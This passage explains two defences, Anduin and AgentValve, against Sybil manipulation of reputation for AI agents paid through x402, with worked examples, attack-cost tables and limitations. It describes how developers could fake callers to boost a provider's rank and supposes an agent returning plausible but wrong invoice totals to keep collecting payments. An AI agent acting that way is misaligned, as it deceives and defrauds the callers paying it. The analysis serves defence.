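*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defends against manipulation by counting only trust that passes through providers the caller has already paid. It is built for x402, a system through which agents pay for online services automatically. It uses only the public history of payments, so it needs no ratings or new records.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm has paid Agent B $4 and is considering Agent D. One other caller has paid $8 to B and $8 to D, and a second has paid $1 to each. Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid and measures how much can flow from the firm through B and the other callers to D. The firm's $4 limits the flow, so D scores 4. This version often produces ties, so Ramji and colleagues added two others. One applies the $4 limit to each of the other callers separately, so D scores 4 + 1 = 5. The "amplified" version multiplies the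 $4 by the number of callers who link B to D and applies the resulting $8 limit to their combined flow, so D scores 8.

If D's developer invents the other callers, the developer gets back what they pay D but not what they pay B. Ramji and colleagues proved that, under all three versions, a fake provider's score can't exceed what its developer has paid outside providers, however many fake callers there are.

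The ratings were tested on 813 buyers who later paid a provider they had never used before. The first column of results shows how often each method ranked that provider first. The second shows the minimum an attacker would have to spend, including transaction fees, to get a fake provider ranked first for all 813 buyers.

| Rating method | Correct first choice | Cost of taking first place |
|---|---|---|
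| Number of payments or payers across the market | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of payers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Money from those payers | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Anduin, basic flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, separate flows | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The amplified version predicted almost as well as counting shared payers, a standard recommendation method, and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. That cost equals 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent. But an attacker can choose which buyers to target, and taking first place for the largest buyer alone cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

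An attacker may also lose less than these costs, because it may be able to use the services it buys from outside providers. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses and that no honest caller has ever paid the fake provider. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that has some real customers and exaggerates its success.

Anduin predicts which provider a buyer will pay next, not how often the provider succeeds. A buyer pays the same for a wrong invoice total as for a right one, and Anduin counts both payments equally. Repeat payments contain some information about quality, but 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment. New buyers get no ratings, and a new provider has none until someone connected to the buyer has paid it.

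### AgentValve

*AgentValve* uses similar paths to limit how much callers can lose, whatever the agent's score. Each link between accounts has a capacity, the amount of money one party is prepared to risk on the other. A payment goes through only if paths from the caller to the agent have enough free capacity, which the software then reserves until the caller gives feedback. Good feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct link worth the amount paid, neutral feedback only releases it, and bad feedback removes it permanently.

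Suppose honest accounts are connected to a group of fake agents by two links, each with a capacity of 10. Every payment from an honest caller to the group has to cross one of those links, so honest callers can have at most 20 at risk there at any time. That limit doesn't change if the fake agents praise each other or create more identities. In the paper's tests, the amount at risk stayed constant as the number of fake agents (Sybils) rose to 10,000, while under two rules based on total feedback it grew in proportion to their number. The constant amount follows from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software implements the design correctly.

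The limit also blocks honest payments. On a network of 1,055 accounts derived from Ethereum transactions, AgentValve admitted at most 50% of sampled requests. For 44%, no set of paths had enough capacity, and limits on the length and number of paths ruled out the other 6%. On denser artificial networks, it admitted nearly all requests. Admitting a payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in transaction fees, which is too much for x402's median payment of one cent but reasonable for larger jobs.

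New agents can enter by paying a fee to receive an equal amount of capacity from a trusted starting account. Honest entrants pay this fee once, while whitewashers pay it each time they return under a new identity. Malicious callers can also destroy capacity between honest accounts by giving bad feedback. They must first pay honest agents to gain access to that capacity, and the design limits the capacity they can destroy to a fixed multiple of what they have paid. The multiple is five when paths have at most six links.

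Anduin and AgentValve protect against different losses, and an operator could use either alongside a posterior.

| | Anduin | AgentValve |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The score that fake callers can create | The money at risk with dishonest agents at one time |
| What it needs | Past payments by the caller | Trusted starting accounts and feedback after each payment |
| Main cost to honest users | No rating for new or unconnected agents | Refused payments when the network is sparse |
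| What it leaves open | Poor work by agents that callers keep paying | Repeated losses over time |

For example, callers could choose an agent by its lower credible bound and use AgentValve to set how much to pay it in advance. The posterior would estimate the agent's chance of success, and the capacity limit would contain the damage if friendly callers had inflated that estimate.

AgentValve limits the amount at risk at any one moment, not the total lost over months. If a caller gives no feedback before the deadline, the software treats the result as neutral and releases the capacity. An agent that returns plausible but wrong invoice totals could therefore keep collecting payments until someone checks the books.
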